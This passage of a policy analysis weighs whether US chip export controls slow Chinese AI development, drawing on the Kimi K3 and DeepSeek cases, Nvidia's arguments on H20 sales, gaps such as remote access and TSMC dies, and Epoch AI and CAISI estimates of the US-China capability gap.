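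Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, in this case Claude Fable's. He gave no evidence. If he is right, some of K3's ability came indirectly from American compute, and K3 is weaker evidence of what a Chinese lab can do alone.

Smuggling is another source of chips, but its scale is uncertain. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, BIS's enforcement staff were still listing the countries with black markets that supply China. The same review, which began soon after K3's release, also covered countries where Chinese firms rented chips legally.

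K3 is good evidence that Chinese labs could get around the controls, but not that they could do without American hardware. LongCat 2.0 is better evidence for the second claim, because the delivery company Meituan says it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips (Fortune, 2026).

Labs that depend on rented chips are also vulnerable to rule changes. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have been well over the November 2026 rule's threshold of about 760 H100s, and 20,000 H200s would be about 26 times the threshold. Moonshot reacted within days by dropping a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

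### Nvidia's case against the H20 restrictions

Nvidia argues that restricting the H20 hurt the United States more than China. It says Chinese labs could adapt by finding other chips or using fewer, while Nvidia lost sales that help fund its research and Chinese programmers gained a reason to move from CUDA to Huawei's software. After the White House accused Moonshot, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued more broadly that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, Stan reported.

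Nvidia has a commercial interest in this debate. Just before the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of the chips. The Institute for Progress also disputed the cost to the United States, arguing that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand and so could use the factory capacity for other customers, including American ones.

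The controls probably hurt China more than Nvidia suggests, at least at first. The Institute for Progress cited an estimate that Huawei's best chip in early 2025 ran inference at about 60 percent of the H100's speed, which would make the H20 about twice as fast as Huawei's chip. Nvidia's argument has become stronger as Huawei's chips have improved. But Huawei still cannot make enough of them, so Chinese companies would probably have bought many more H20s if they could.

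## The case that the controls still slow Chinese AI

Some of the best evidence that the controls work comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In an interview that ChinaTalk translated in 2024, before DeepSeek-V3 came out, Liang said money had never been the company's problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, repeated the remark in *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025). Liang had little to gain by saying this, since it gives the US government a reason to keep the bans.

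DeepSeek's success is also a weaker argument against the controls than it first seemed. In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, a Carnegie Endowment discussion, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek bought most of its chips when it was still legal to sell them to China. They argued that the controls only began to have a real effect in October 2023. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore evidence more about the first rule than about the rules that replaced it.

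They also separated two aims of the controls. One was to stop China from training any highly capable model, and DeepSeek had cast doubt on that. The other was to slow the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and armed forces. Using AI that widely takes far more compute than training a single model, so DeepSeek's small training run did not show that the controls had failed at the second aim. That aim is easier to defend but harder to test, because testing it requires an estimate of how fast AI would have spread without the controls.

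### Whether efficiency replaces compute

Critics of the controls say DeepSeek showed that clever engineering can replace chips. Brundage replied that if having fewer chips were an advantage, the United States should take chips away from its own companies.

A lab's useful compute is roughly its number of chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. Suppose an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one. If the Chinese lab doubles its efficiency, the American lead in useful compute falls to five times. If the Chinese lab then publishes its method, as DeepSeek did, and the American lab adopts it, both can train better models than before, but the American lead is ten times again.

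A large lead in compute may still produce only a small lead in ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, and that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many, for Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. Moonshot's model scored 145 on Epoch's index of AI ability, and Grok 4 scored 147. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and Moonshot could learn from four more months of other people's research. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the view that chips alone determine ability.

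But besides the final training run, labs need chips to try out ideas, generate training data and serve customers. Brundage argued that even if the US and China both had the best possible model, the country with more chips could run more copies of it, on more problems at once.

Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, four days after announcing Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its compute. The pause shows that a lab known for its efficiency could have used more chips, but it does not prove that the controls caused the shortage, since American companies run short of chips too.

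Chinese labs also scale up when they can. Moonshot reportedly trained K3 on about ten times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. In November 2026 another lab, Z.ai, released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. But Z.ai was already building a successor with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai would have had less reason to build the larger model if efficiency could replace compute.

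### How much compute came through gaps in the rules

Nobody has a full count of the compute that China gained through gaps in the controls, but some of the known amounts are large. The Institute for Progress says that, apart from the chips Nvidia sold legally, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than three million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in breach of US rules. Huawei got over two million of them through shell companies, enough for about a million of its Ascend 910C chips, which use two each.

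These dies make it hard to tell how much China can produce by itself. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis from July 2025, reports that US government sources put Huawei's capacity for that year at 200,000 Ascend chips. Other estimates, which included the dies from TSMC in Taiwan, reached 700,000 or more. If the higher estimates are right, most of Huawei's chips that year may have used dies that TSMC was not supposed to supply. Nvidia, for comparison, had already shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips that year.

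Enforcement was another gap. A separate US rule forbids the export of chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. The Institute for Progress calculated that a data centre with more than about 2,700 H20s would count as one. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered around 1.3 million H20s in early 2025, so they would have needed almost 500 separate data centres to obey the rule. The institute thought this unlikely because AI companies gain so much from putting their chips together, and it suspected that DeepSeek's cluster had also broken the rule. Soon afterwards, the US government told Nvidia that its H20 exports did fall under the restriction.

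Remote access was probably the most important gap in the controls by 2026. The German news report *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026) cites The Information's finding that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

The market has already reacted to the November 2026 rule on remote access. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300, a Blackwell chip, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later. Rental prices move for many reasons, but one would expect a fall if Chinese customers had been a large part of the market. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gives an idea of the mood among Chinese developers.

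Opponents of the controls can reply that there was always another gap. The US government took four years to restrict remote access, and Chinese companies may find a new route before it acts again. That is a good argument against expecting the controls to stop Chinese AI altogether, but a weaker one against the claim that they slow it down, since each new route takes time and money to set up and may close without much warning.

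### Whether the controls speed up China's chip industry

Rhodium Group thinks the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Brundage was less sure that the controls had led China to invest more, but he thought they were slowing China down either way.

It is plausible that the ban on advanced chips sends Huawei more customers while the restrictions on chipmaking tools limit how many chips it can make. Together, these effects should raise prices and prolong shortages, as happened with Huawei in 2026.

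The controls have probably increased investment in Chinese chips while reducing what that investment produces. It still produces something, as Meituan's LongCat 2.0 suggests. If Chinese toolmakers catch up, the limit on supply would ease and the extra investment would remain. Foreign companies have also weakened that limit. Rhodium noted in 2025 that Tokyo Electron and ASML could still service machines that SMIC used to make advanced chips.

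### Selling chips to China

When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales in 2025, it adopted much of the company's argument. The argument was that Chinese developers who kept using American chips and software would stay dependent on them, and that Huawei would have fewer customers to learn from. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted those developers "addicted to the American AI stack".

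Rhodium describes this as a choice between two policies. "Freeze-in-place", the Biden approach, holds China to a fixed level of technology, which Huawei will eventually pass. A "sliding scale" lets Nvidia sell better chips to China as Huawei's improve, so that Nvidia's offerings stay competitive.

Rhodium agreed that Nvidia would find buyers in the short term, because CUDA was much easier to use than Huawei's equivalent, but it doubted that this dependence on CUDA would last. Huawei was working on software to let programs written for CUDA run on its own chips. Its phone operating system had similarly run Android apps until Huawei was ready to drop Android in 2024. A sliding scale would also give the Chinese government a reason to support Huawei, since Washington would allow better Nvidia chips as Huawei's improved. The government had other ways to push companies towards Chinese chips, including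 energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically barred new H20 installations, whether or not officials enforced them.

The Institute for Progress was more concerned with the effect of the chips' arrival. The 1.3 million H20s on order in 2025 would have more than doubled China's stock, and Huawei could not have supplied comparable chips in that quantity. Quantity also matters legally because, under US regulations, a foreign product undermines the case for a control only if it is of similar quality and available in large enough numbers.

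The evidence from 2026 favours the institute on this point. Huawei is already short of chips, so an Nvidia chip sold to China mostly adds to the country's compute instead of taking a sale from Huawei. Competition from Nvidia might still force Huawei to lower its prices and leave it less to invest, but that effect is indirect, while the extra compute is available immediately.

Nvidia's prediction about dependence has been more accurate for training than for inference. Leading Chinese labs still train mainly on Nvidia chips, but DeepSeek has turned to Huawei to run its models. It is hard to attribute either outcome to the sales policy, which was barely tested before Nvidia's limited H200 shipments stopped.

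Chinese dependence on American chips gives the United States leverage only if Washington is prepared to cut off the supply. The November rule could hurt Moonshot because Moonshot relied on Nvidia, which supports Nvidia's view that dependence is worth having. But each cut gives Chinese companies another reason to switch to Huawei, which reduces that leverage.

### How far behind Chinese models are

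Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model's score on its index and measured the time since the best American score was last no higher. It treated scores within one point as equal.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, got a similar result for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI used a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, a, and each task a difficulty, d. The chance that the model solves the task is

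p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−d))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI's software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so a hard task provides more information about the strongest models than an easy one they all solve. By this measure, GPT-5.5 should solve more than nine in ten tasks at the difficulty where DeepSeek V4 solves half.

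DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent on one mathematics competition, compared with 100 percent for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5. Labs cannot prepare for a test they have never seen, so these results are more informative. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, but it chose its tests before it saw the scores.

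Kimi K3 reopened the argument in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that the model ranked first in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Three months earlier, Caixin Global (2026) had reported a Stanford finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart.

K3's lead did not extend to mathematics or hacking. It solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems in a mathematics test run by Epoch, according to The Decoder, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American testing institutes, tested hacking with 41 known software flaws. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target, while the strongest American models achieved it 20 times on average.

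*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), gives the closest thing to an overall figure for K3. It uses early test results to estimate K3's score on Epoch's index, which puts the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier. But that score has a wide margin of error, so the gap could be anywhere from about three to about eight months when measured against Epoch's scores for American models. On another popular index, which gives more weight to coding and office tasks, the analyst found a gap of less than two months.

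All of these figures measure how long ago American models were at the Chinese level. China might need longer than that to reach the current American level. On the analyst's trend lines, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until about March 2027, 11 months after it was announced in April 2026.

The gap between US and Chinese models may have narrowed somewhat. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This is not a comparison between countries, but nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

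### The missing comparison

None of these measurements shows how far behind China would be without the controls. A gap of seven months could be entirely the result of the controls, or it could have existed anyway. Epoch's data also can't be used to compare the gap before and after the controls, because they begin in January 2023, three months after the first controls.

Factors other than the controls could have produced a gap between American and Chinese AI. American companies have more money to spend, and the Chinese government held back its own technology industry with a crackdown from 2020 to 2022, as Sheehan and Winter-Levy noted. Epoch also observed that the gap between the countries closely resembles the gap between open and closed models, so it might partly reflect how companies choose to release their models.

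European labs are a rough comparison because they could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored about 135 on Epoch's index, while a model Alibaba had released a week earlier scored 139. Access to chips is clearly not enough by itself. But China has more AI engineers and larger technology companies than France, so we can't tell from this comparison what China would have done with the same access.

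A small gap does not prove that the controls failed. Stockpiles, rented chips and distillation may all have weakened the controls' effect, and catching up is generally easier than leading. The analyst behind the K3 estimate also thought American labs were holding back their strongest models, which would make the public gap smaller than the real one.

The rule on remote access could provide some of the missing evidence, because it changed Chinese labs' access to compute on a known date. Unnamed people told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. On that schedule, Kimi K4 would not appear until about mid-2027.

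A delay of that kind would matter, because a model falls further behind for every month that its maker has nothing new to release. If each Moonshot model came out five months behind the American frontier, it would be 11 months behind when its successor arrived six months later. With a year between releases it would be 17 months behind. (The gap for China as a whole would grow less, since other labs would release models in the meantime.)

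Moonshot's estimate is conditional, and the company may not lose everything it rents, because the new rule does not ban all renting. A longer wait for K4 would not prove that the chip rules caused the delay, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder over the same period. According to one of the newspaper's sources, Z.ai had already fallen behind schedule on its next large model partly for that reason. If Chinese releases slow in 2027, it will be difficult to tell how much of the delay came from the chip rules and how much from the loss of American models to learn from.
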